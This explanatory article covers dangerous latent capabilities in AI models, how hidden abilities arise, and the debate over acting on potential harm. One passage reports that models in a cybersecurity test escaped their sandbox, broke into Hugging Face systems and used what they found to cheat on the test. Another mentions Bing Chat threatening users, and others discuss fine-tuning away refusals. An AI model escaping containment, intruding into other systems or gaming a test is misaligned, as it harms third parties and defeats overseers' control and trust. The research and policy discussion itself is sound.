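# Whether AI Models Contain Dangerous Latent Capabilities, and Whether Potential Harm Should Guide Their Design

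## What it means for a model to hold a dangerous ability

A dangerous latent capability is an ability that could help someone do serious harm and that an artificial intelligence (AI) model does not show in ordinary use. The models in question are generative, meaning they produce text, computer code, images or other material on request. They include the models behind image generators and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers build them by training on very large collections of data, not by adding abilities one at a time, so even the developer has no complete list of what a finished model can do. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about whether a developer should act on a dangerous ability before it leads to harm. Their disagreement affects how developers choose training data, test models and release them.

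In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released the same model to the general public as Claude Fable 5 and, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers as Claude Mythos 5. A safeguard is any measure that keeps people from using a capability for harm. One of Fable 5's safeguards is a classifier, a separate AI system that screens for potential misuse. If a programmer asks Fable 5 how an intruder could exploit a software flaw, the classifier passes the question to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. A vetted security engineer can ask Mythos 5 the same question and get the stronger model's answer.

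Fable's users see a notice when the switch happens. Without it, a programmer who judged by the answer alone would wrongly conclude that Fable 5 was mediocre at this sort of work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes a single model, open to everyone as Fable and to approved organisations as Mythos.

### How developers make a model and put it to use

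A language model is essentially a mathematical function. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) sets out its parts. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The function takes the list of tokens so far and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Another procedure turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The scores depend on the function's parameters, also called weights, which are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts.

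Most of that adjustment happens in pretraining. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the function and gradually changes the weights so that the scores better predict the next token. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into something that answers questions, and to produce refusals by training on examples of declining harmful requests.

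A prompt is the text that a person gives the model. Many services put a set of standing instructions, called a system prompt, before it, and the user may never see them. A model that answers a vague question badly may answer a precise one well, or may succeed once it has a search engine, a way to run code or more time to work through intermediate steps. So a poor answer, like a refusal, is weak evidence that the model could not give a better one.

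Whether a model has a dangerous ability also depends on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin define the model as the function and its weights, and treat system prompts, content filters and other surrounding software as background conditions that a tester can vary. By that definition, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same capabilities, because they differ only in what surrounds the model.

A developer's control over the software around a model depends on who holds the weights. People can use a closed-weight model only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor and restrict use. Anthropic keeps a record of all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to help it detect attacks, and it once suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before restoring it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them.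 The download does not include filters that run on the developer's servers, and the new owner can fine-tune the model to stop refusing. The developer also cannot recall the copies, since open-weight models "come with no undo button" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). This difference applies to highly capable models too. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months.

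### From ability to harm

Talk of "dangerous models" often conflates four claims: that a model can do something, that it tends to do it, that someone has both access to the model and a motive to misuse it, and that harm follows. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the European Union's AI Act, makes a similar distinction among capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects.

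Capability is the hardest of these to define. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They use quotation marks because they do not assume that a model is an agent. To apply the definition, a tester has to choose a set of queries and a standard of success. They give the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. An examiner shows him some of each and compares his verdicts with the known facts. If the examiner uses only Yuan dynasty vases, a good score is evidence of Kevin's ability with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Their example can be extended to refusals. If Kevin declines to look at the vases, the examiner learns nothing about his ability, just as a tester learns nothing about a language model's ability when it refuses a query.

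A latent capability is something a model does not do in ordinary use but can do with the right prompt, tool or further training. Including further training makes the definition less precise. A little fine-tuning may bring out an ability the model already had, but enough of it can teach the model a new one, and the boundary between the two is not obvious.

Elicitation is the attempt to get a model's best possible performance on a task. A tester might rewrite the prompt, supply tools, allow more computing time or fine-tune the model. Under the European Commission's code, developers must be at least as skilled at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. They must also test the model with the kind of tools they expect it to have in use. The ability that matters for safety is the one a determined person could draw out, which may be well above what a casual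 user sees.

A propensity is a model's tendency to behave in one way rather than another. Refusal training changes propensity by making the model less likely to answer certain requests, but it does not necessarily remove the ability to answer them. A capable model can also be harmful without having a bad propensity. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno points out that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, which means departing from what its developers and users intend. For example, a model that obediently helps a malicious user is doing what that user asked.

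The danger also depends on who is using the model. Much knowledge about software flaws and viruses is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses, and most people who ask a model about it have a legitimate reason. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to deliver gene therapies. It outperformed specialised protein models, though Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. A researcher could use that ability to develop a treatment, but someone else might use it to help design a dangerous virus.

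If the person does mean harm, the model's contribution can be measured as uplift, which is how much better the person does at a task with the model than with the means they already had, such as a search engine, a textbook or a knowledgeable friend. Uplift depends on both the person and the model, so the model's own performance is not enough to determine it. Harding and Sharadin note that a model that cannot create malware by itself might still enable inexperienced programmers to create it. Conversely, a model may perform very well at a task but provide little uplift to a person who could already do it.

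CSIS's guide describes the remaining distance as a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the rungs are the expertise, money, materials, equipment and staff the actor can draw on. A model can add rungs by supplying information, writing code or finding out why a step failed. It may explain uranium enrichment, but it does not supply the centrifuges. A novice may lack so many rungs that the explanation changes nothing, while a state with laboratories and trained scientists may lack only a few. On this account, a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a real barrier for somebody, so it makes little sense to call a skill dangerous in the abstract.

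Observed harm is real-world damage that someone has traced to the use of a model. It excludes what the European Commission's code calls a near miss, when a serious incident could have happened but did not. It also excludes damage that a model may have contributed to if no one has established the link.

A model can have a dangerous ability without having a tendency to use it, without anyone who has access wanting to misuse it, and without any harm resulting. Imagine that a company trains a model that can find and exploit flaws in hospital software, then fine-tunes it to decline such requests. The company keeps the weights on its own secured machines, and only engineers with no wish to attack a hospital have access. If the company later publishes the weights, the model's capability stays the same, but a very large number of people can now get the model and train away its refusals.

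A dangerous ability can lead to harm without a malicious person. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had found a way out of their isolated environment and onto the internet. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, as related in CSIS's guide, the models then broke into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. OpenAI had given them a cybersecurity task, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. The models' own propensities took the place of a human attacker's motive, and investigators could trace the intrusion to particular models.

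### When developers take the three decisions

A developer can address a dangerous ability at three main points: when choosing the training data, when testing the model and when releasing it. The developer knows different things at each point.

Developers choose pretraining data before there is a finished model to test. A developer who worries about a subject can remove material on it from the data, which is called pretraining data filtering. The developer can study earlier or smaller models, but any conclusion about the new one is a forecast. The decision to remove the material or keep it therefore always rests on expected harm. A developer who regrets the decision has to repeat the training, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for the most advanced models, or try to correct the finished model by other means.

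Testing can begin during training. The European Commission's code provides for lighter checks at set points, such as when training has used a given amount of computing power, and for a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. Developers have to decide which abilities to look for and how much effort to put into elicitation. At this stage they learn what a particular model can do under particular conditions, but not yet how the public will use it.

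After the full assessment, the developer decides who gets access, with which safeguards, and whether to publish the weights. It can make this decision in stages. Anthropic offered an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group in April 2026, and released Fable 5 to the public two months later, once it judged its new safeguards strong enough. A developer that keeps the weights closed can revise the decision as reports of misuse come in, but publishing the weights is irreversible. Evidence of actual harm normally comes only after release, though tests can also cause damage, as happened in the Hugging Face intrusion.

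People disagree about how much a developer should do at each of these points, and on what grounds. Some would act on potential harm, holding that good reason to expect serious damage is enough to justify filtering data or restricting release, even if nobody has yet traced such damage to a model. Others would wait for evidence and have developers impose restrictions only where there are signs of marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing technology already makes possible. A third, intermediate view is that developers should set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability fixed in advance, and promise stronger safeguards when testing shows that a model has reached one.

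## How a model comes to hold abilities it does not show

All three positions assume that a model can have an ability before anyone sees the model use it. Researchers have observed this in models small enough to analyze in detail, and reports on larger models fit much of what they found. It can happen in three main ways. A model may learn to combine concepts it learned separately before an ordinary prompt can elicit the combination. Fine-tuning may suppress an ability without removing it. Training for legitimate work may also build a harmful skill, because the legitimate and harmful work require most of the same abilities.

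### An image model and a small blue circle

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Each image was 32 pixels square and showed one circle. The training set contained 2,048 pictures each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, and the prompt was a set of numbers giving the colour and size. The researchers then prompted the model for a small blue circle. The training pictures included none, so the model could succeed only by treating colour and size as properties that vary independently.

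The researchers tracked the model's progress in what they call a concept space, a coordinate system with one axis for each independent property of the pictures. With colour on one axis and size on the other, the four kinds of circle sit at the corners of a square, and the training data covers three of them. A separate classifier judged the colour and size of each picture the model drew, so the researchers could plot the model's attempts at the fourth corner as a path across the square.

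How quickly the model learns a property depends on its concept signal. Let z be the list of property values for a picture, and let G be the process that turns the list into pixels. The concept signal of property i is

σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|

The strength of a property's signal is how much the picture changes when that property changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A vivid red and a vivid blue have very different pixel values, while a greyish red and a greyish blue are close together, so the vivid pair gives colour a stronger signal. A diffusion model learns by predicting the noise added to a picture, and it reduces its error most by learning the properties that change the picture most. When Park and colleagues increased the contrast between the colours, the model learned colour in fewer steps. It also learned size in fewer steps when they widened the gap between the sizes.

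Early in training, the model responds to a request for a small blue circle with something close to its training data. It gets the property with the stronger signal right and the other one wrong. If colour has the stronger signal, it draws a large blue circle, and if size does, a small red one. Later its path through concept space turns sharply towards the missing corner. Park and colleagues reproduce the turn with a simple equation for the point the model is heading towards:

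d(t) = z̃ + (ẑ − z̃) · 1/(1 + e^−(t − t̃))

Here z̃ is the wrong corner, ẑ is the right one, t is training time, and t̃ sets when the switch happens. The equation describes the shape of the path but does not explain why the switch happens.

The researchers suspected that the model already had the ability at the turn, even though its pictures were still wrong. They took checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from five runs and tried to get small blue circles from each in three ways. The first was an ordinary prompt, and the second was an exaggerated prompt that specified a much purer blue than the training pictures typically had. The third was to intervene inside the model. The network converts a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that the rest of the network uses, and the researchers added a "blue" component to this vector and subtracted a "large" one.

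From about 6,000 training steps onward, both the exaggerated prompt and the internal change consistently produced small blue circles. With ordinary prompts, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, while others failed. Park and colleagues conclude that the model learns in two phases, first gaining the ability to vary colour and size separately and then learning to connect the ordinary prompt to that ability. The error and accuracy curves that developers usually watch did not show when the first phase ended.

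Their evidence about the second phase is less consistent. They took the part of the finished model that converts prompts into vectors and put it into earlier checkpoints. In some runs, but not others, this brought the ability out at about the same time as the other two methods did. Where it worked, the result suggests that only the connection to the prompt had been missing.

Incomplete labels can widen the gap between having the ability and showing it. In a variant with triangles, the researchers removed the word "red" from some of the labels on red triangles. The more labels they masked, the more the model treated redness as part of being a triangle. When asked for blue triangles, it drew purple ones and eventually red ones. With half the labels masked, exaggerated prompts reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000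 steps. Park and colleagues compare this to a much larger image generator that drew a red strawberry when they asked for a yellow one.

They also ran the test on photographs of celebrities, leaving out every picture of a woman in a hat. After two million training steps, the model still did not draw women in hats on request. It did draw them when they intervened on its internal representations, with accuracy rising at around 500,000 steps. In a version that left out smiling women, the path turned as before, but the model had not fully mastered the combination when training ended. In the hat test, removing every example of the combination did not prevent the model from becoming able to draw it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to control a model through its data. The same problem arises for commercial image generators.

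### Competence and performance

Park and colleagues describe the gap with a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is using it in a particular situation. Their example is a bilingual person who normally speaks one language and uses the other only when the situation calls for it, so someone who heard only the first would underestimate what the speaker knows. Similarly, language models did poorly on several tasks in a large benchmark called BIG-Bench, but later work got much better results by prompting them to write out intermediate steps.

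The distinction needs a limit, because otherwise anything that enough tampering could produce would count as a latent ability. In the circle experiment, timing provides that limit, because the same interventions failed on checkpoints from before the turn and so could not have produced the drawings by themselves. The researchers tried several strengths of intervention and, for the exaggerated prompts, reported the best result. That is a reasonable way to test whether an ability exists, but it does not show how easily an ordinary user would find it by accident.

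Models' ability to combine what they have learned also has limits. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained diffusion models from scratch on simple shapes and varied which values and combinations the models saw. Models that had seen many different combinations a few times each did better on new ones than models that had seen a few combinations many times. The models were much worse at going beyond the range of their training data. After training on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, they could draw circles with a radius of 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. After training on pictures of two to seven objects, they averaged 52.5% accuracy when asked for none, one, eight or nine. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference to either result.

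These scores measure what the models drew on request, so in Park and colleagues' terms they measure performance, and some models that failed may still be competent. Even so, the results suggest that a model trained on very varied data could plausibly have a latent ability to combine familiar elements in new ways. There is much less reason to expect it to do something far outside anything it has seen.

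*How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) reports that diffusion models learn the rules for combining parts one level at a time. With little training, their output is coherent only over short stretches, which lengthen as training continues. The same pattern appeared in models trained on web text and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A model might therefore be able to handle neighbouring steps of a long task well before it can complete all of it.

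### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

A language model can also stop showing an ability it still has. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning usually leaves abilities learned in pretraining in place and adds a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. If the pretrained model computes f(x), the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is the wrapper.

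One of their experiments used a small model that had learned to count how often the letters a, b and c appeared in a string. The researchers fine-tuned it to count only b, using strings in which b always appeared exactly one more time than a. The model could therefore get the right answer by using its existing ability to count a's and adding one. To find out whether it was doing this, they deleted the neurons that most interfered with the original task. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, which makes small adjustments to the weights, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons was enough to make the model go back to counting a's and get worse at the new task.

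They then tried something closer to ordinary language. They pretrained models to write simple children's stories with features such as plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and finally trained them to write twists again. Some of the fine-tuning methods barely worked, and one model still put twists in 69% of its stories. The two models that dropped to 12% allow the fairest comparison, because a control model that had never trained on stories with twists also started at 12%. After 30 steps of retraining, the two models wrote twists in 56% and 44% of their stories, against 31% for the control. After 300 steps, they reached 69% and 81%, against 44%. The hidden ability made relearning faster, but by 3,000 steps the control had caught up.

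If refusal training is also a wrapper, that would help explain why people can undo it with fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues warn that a user might even undo it by accident while training the model for an unrelated purpose. But their models were tiny, and larger changes to the weights sometimes altered the underlying computation too, so fine-tuning may still be able to remove an ability.

Later work supports the idea of masking in larger models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, cites evidence that simple changes to a fine-tuned model can easily uncover abilities that fine-tuning has masked. Training can mask safeguards in much the same way as dangerous abilities. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) describes a group of language models that became less safe after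 extra training in reasoning, although their earlier safety mechanisms were still there. Removing the components associated with reasoning fully restored safe behaviour, while special prompts restored it only in part.

### When training adds something new

The wrapper account does not cover every kind of further training. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews a dispute over whether this creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. A model trained this way beats its predecessor on the first attempt, but the predecessor often catches up when allowed many attempts, which one side takes as evidence that the abilities already existed. The other side cites experiments in which models that had learned two functions separately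 then learned, through reinforcement learning, to apply one to the result of the other.

Qu answers that it depends on what the model can do beforehand. He taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit, wrapping round after nine. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none of them solved any of 150 problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts at each problem.

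Reinforcement learning then did not improve two of the three models, because they never produced a correct solution for it to reward. The third rose to about 48% on its first attempts. According to its logs, it had solved 6 out of 2,000 problems in the training set, so the training had some correct solutions to reward. When Qu first gave the models 300 worked examples of mixed problems, the same reinforcement learning brought all three to between 87% and 99%.

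This qualifies the circle experiment, because a model can have every part of a skill and still be unable to combine them. Evidence about the parts therefore does not settle whether the model has the whole skill. But 300 examples is not many, so someone who has downloaded an open-weight model may be able to supply the missing step with little effort.

Whether those examples revealed an ability or created one depends partly on definitions. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" for training that makes a model more reliable at things it can already reach, and "creation" for training that extends its reach. By that standard, the examples look more like creation for the two models that had never found a solution. But a model's reach depends on how many attempts it is allowed, and, as Qu also notes, no finite number of failures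 can distinguish an impossible answer from a very rare one.

### Harmful skill as a by-product of useful skill

The third mechanism is that a model can become good at something harmful because it has become good at something useful, without any masking or unusual training. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the clearest reported case. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit software flaws. The paper attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which it says also made the model better at repairing flaws.

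Skill at repairing flaws and skill at exploiting them would improve together because both start with the same steps. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, work out when it misbehaves, and run the program to check. An attacker has to do the same before exploiting the flaw. A developer who trains a model on these steps to improve repair therefore also teaches it much of what an attacker needs to do. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but it is a developer's judgement about one model and does not isolate the cause as a controlled experiment would.

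There is also evidence that general skill in science does not always include knowledge of specific hazards. *FUSE* (2026), a set of tests for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, includes 3,773 questions of varying specificity. Some models scored much lower on a subset labelled "enabling knowledge" than on the full set. The gap was 16.8 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, and 14.8 for the more recent Kimi K3. A good overall score can therefore be a poor guide to how much a model knows about a particular hazard.

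In cybersecurity, *CyberCertBench* (2026) found that even the largest models it tested scored below 40% on the hardest questions about a standard for industrial control systems and about one vendor's certification. Larger models did hardly any better on the industrial standard. Low scores were partly to be expected, because the hardest questions were defined as those that models most often got wrong. Knowing the wording of a standard also differs from finding a flaw in a program. Still, the result fits with those from *FUSE*. General training seems most likely to produce a harmful skill when the skill's parts are common in ordinary work, and less likely to supply obscure facts that appear in few documents.

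### From small models to large ones

Outside researchers cannot repeat the circle experiment on a leading commercial model, because they have neither its training data nor its checkpoints. Park and colleagues did briefly test Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used image generator, and found that exaggerated prompts could help it produce unusual combinations. They present this only as a proof of concept, and acknowledge that real concepts, unlike colour and size, are often hierarchical or depend on relations between things.

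*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) followed models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Skills emerged in much the same order across model families, and the order reflected how skills build on one another. The paper also used the models' internal representations to predict how performance on a combined task would develop, without testing the task itself.

The timing of a particular ability is less regular. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), abilities appear abruptly, at points that vary with the random numbers from which training starts. Each appears when the model learns a relevant attention pattern, meaning which earlier parts of the text it draws on. Copying a learned pattern into an earlier checkpoint can make the ability appear sooner. This is similar to the circle experiment but is weaker evidence of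 a hidden ability, because the copied pattern came from later training and the earlier checkpoint lacked that part of the ability. Park and colleagues could get small blue circles from a checkpoint by adjusting what it already contained.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked 30 identically configured small language models as they learned induction, the ability to continue a pattern that has appeared earlier in the text. A simpler internal component formed first, typically 975 steps earlier, and its timing predicted the arrival of induction almost perfectly. But the component also formed in all ten runs designed so that the models could not learn induction, giving a false alarm each time. A precursor is therefore a reason to keep watching a model, but it does not show that the model has the ability.

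The best evidence of gaps between competence and performance in large models concerns facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could usually answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. A model might be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

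GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the most capable models in the study, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% without working through intermediate steps. The standard is strict, since missing one question out of four counts as a failure. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, so they did have much of the knowledge that had seemed missing.

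Repeated attempts do not always bring out what a model knows. *Inside-Out* (2025) found that on an average of 7.2% of questions, a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong one but did not produce it in 1,000 attempts. A small hint might help in such cases. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests for hidden knowledge by supplying only the first token of the answer, and uses misleading first tokens as a comparison.

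These results are good evidence that large models contain more knowledge than their answers to ordinary questions show. They are weaker evidence about dangerous skills, since recalling a fact is much simpler than carrying out a long task. Evidence for the stronger claim, that a complete ability arrives suddenly and then stays hidden, still comes mainly from small image models.

### What a model's internal representations can show

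Since prompts can miss an ability, researchers can also look for it inside the model. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, which are the numbers its network produces while processing an input. If a probe can tell from the activations whether a sentence is about chemistry, for example, then the activations contain that information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount how researchers in the late 2010s used probes to catalogue much of what networks represent. They caution that researchers need to be careful when deciding what the presence of such information proves.

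The main difficulty is that the probe is itself trained, so it may pick up a pattern that the rest of the network ignores. *Representation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes information from exploitability, because a probe may be able to decode something that the network's later layers cannot use. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites experiments in which probes were highly accurate at detecting properties that the model did not need for its task. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers can remove it from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

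A failed probe also proves little. Many probes are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that such a probe can miss information the network holds in a more complicated form.

The circle and wrapper experiments are more convincing than a probe alone because the researchers changed something and the model's behaviour changed with it. Jain and colleagues also used a probe, which could still recover the old letter count after fine-tuning. That result would have been ambiguous on its own, but deleting a few neurons also made the model start counting the old letter again.

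Behavioural tests can mislead in a similar way if they isolate one part of a skill. In one of Qu's conditions, the models learned the digit-adding operation only from examples that mixed it with the other operation. They almost always failed when he asked for digit-adding alone, but they sometimes used it correctly while solving a longer problem. A tester who had checked only digit-adding alone would have concluded that the models could not do it.

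## The case for acting on potential harm

Tests and probes can miss a dangerous ability, so a developer sometimes has to choose training data or release a model without knowing whether the ability is there. People who favour acting on potential harm think the developer should take precautions anyway. For them, a worrying test result or a detailed account of how an attack could succeed may be enough evidence, even if no one has been harmed yet.

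### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit on AI safety, describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI can gain abilities faster than researchers can gather evidence about the risks. A government that acts early may impose measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk at all. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), adds that ineffective early measures can become entrenched.

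The dilemma favours precaution only if waiting is the worse mistake, at least for some kinds of harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that it is in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, but only for "severe harm", meaning incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity. They say developers cannot wait for such incidents to happen before deciding how to prevent them. They also admit that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive.

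OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) takes the same view of biological weapons. The company says it is not "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. But it acknowledges that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" and cannot definitively predict misuse. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

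Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, go further and argue that a lack of evidence can be a reason to regulate. They are responding to people such as California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and called for regulation based on empirical evidence. They mainly reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study the harms they can measure, and some harms are much harder to measure than others.

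Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They invite readers to guess the origin of three quotations urging caution about regulation, which are hard to tell apart. One comes from a doctor's 1965 testimony to the US Congress about smoking, one from a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter about the California AI bill. S. J. Green, who helped run British American Tobacco's campaign of delay before breaking with the company, later wrote that a "demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

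This history shows that people can call for evidence in order to stall, but not that everyone who calls for it is doing so. Tobacco is also a weak precedent for acting before harm is observed. A 1964 report by the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the industry was denying harm that researchers had observed. Damage to the ozone layer is a closer match. Scientists predicted it before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it, according to a passage by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway that Casper and colleagues quote.

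### When the first sign of harm is the catastrophe

Casper and colleagues' other example is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. They say this record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings before the tenth launch. The warnings were evidence of danger, but anyone who would accept only an accident as proof would have had to wait until the crew died.

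A safe record is especially weak evidence of safety when the harm is very rare. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates a 0.15% chance per year that one person or a very small group will start an epidemic with an engineered virus. He thinks the annual chance would rise to about 1% if future AI systems could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack, and nobody added safeguards.

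A government that waited to see which figure was right would learn very little from ten years without such an epidemic. The probability of that happening is 98.5% if the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.15%, and still about 90% if the annual chance is 1%. Yet Righetti puts the difference between the two figures at about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

The argument for acting before harm is observed is much weaker for harms that are common and mostly small. Criminals already use AI for fraud and blackmail, and a developer can learn from those cases before a much larger one occurs. Near misses can also warn of a rare disaster. The argument is therefore strongest for a fairly narrow class of dangers, in which one event could be enormous and smaller events may not come first.

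### Releases that nobody can undo

A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find one elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone switch to a corrected version. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes every precaution before release more important.

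Open models can also be nearly as capable as closed ones in the areas that cause most concern. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, one of its first open-weight language models since 2019. In OpenAI's test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model. *Beyond the Binary* concludes that, because release is irreversible, a developer must not release a model at all if it cannot do so safely.

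Irreversibility is a better argument for delay than for permanent secrecy. While the weights stay closed, outside researchers cannot study them freely and small companies cannot adapt them, for instance to languages that large developers neglect, but the developer has time to test the model and improve its safeguards. Delay achieves little if the developer learns nothing from it, or if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. But a developer cannot always justify a release on the grounds that it adds little to the risk from what is already available. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can raise risk substantially even if each increase looks acceptable.

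Publishing the weights also makes harm harder to trace. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers of open models cannot monitor use, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. If criminals misused an open model and a closed one equally often, the closed model would probably have more recorded misuse, because its developer could see what they were doing. An update to the first safety report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), says that people have already fine-tuned many open models to perform harmful tasks or disable their safeguards. Such fine-tuning is evidence of preparation for misuse, but it does not show how much damage followed.

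So a lack of recorded harm from open models is poor evidence that they are safe, and no evidence that they have done serious damage. The gap in the record matters less for the largest harms, because people would notice an epidemic or a long power cut even if nobody could establish that a model had contributed to it.

### Choosing data and proving safety

Developers already have to choose training data before anyone can observe harm. Some biosecurity researchers want to act even earlier, before the data reaches developers. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting new biological data into five levels. The vast majority would fall in the lowest level, which carries no restrictions. The higher levels would cover data that could teach a model what makes a virus more dangerous. Approved researchers would analyze the most sensitive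 data in a secure environment and could not take it away. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on limits to early genetic engineering.

Some evidence suggests that such controls would work. When developers left certain virus data out of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, the models did worse on virus-related tests. When members of Bloomfield's team fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of data that had been left out, its predictions improved. Filtering by a developer therefore offers limited protection if others can still get the data online. Jassi Pannu, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so some leading ones guess what to leave out.

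Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels hypotheses. They assume that a model needs closely related data to acquire an ability, and say the scheme would need revision if models can generalise well enough from less sensitive data. That possibility should be taken seriously, because an image model learned to represent women in hats without seeing an example. They would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when sharing data quickly could save lives. These limits make the proposal easier to defend than a general ban on sharing biological data.

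Another argument for precaution is that governments already require it for aircraft and medicines. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it, and a drug company normally has to run trials before it can sell a medicine. In both cases the maker has to show that the product is safe enough, and the regulator can act before anyone dies. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that some frameworks for managing AI risk already require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. Shah and colleagues call for a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. One way to make this case is to argue that the model is unable to cause the harm.

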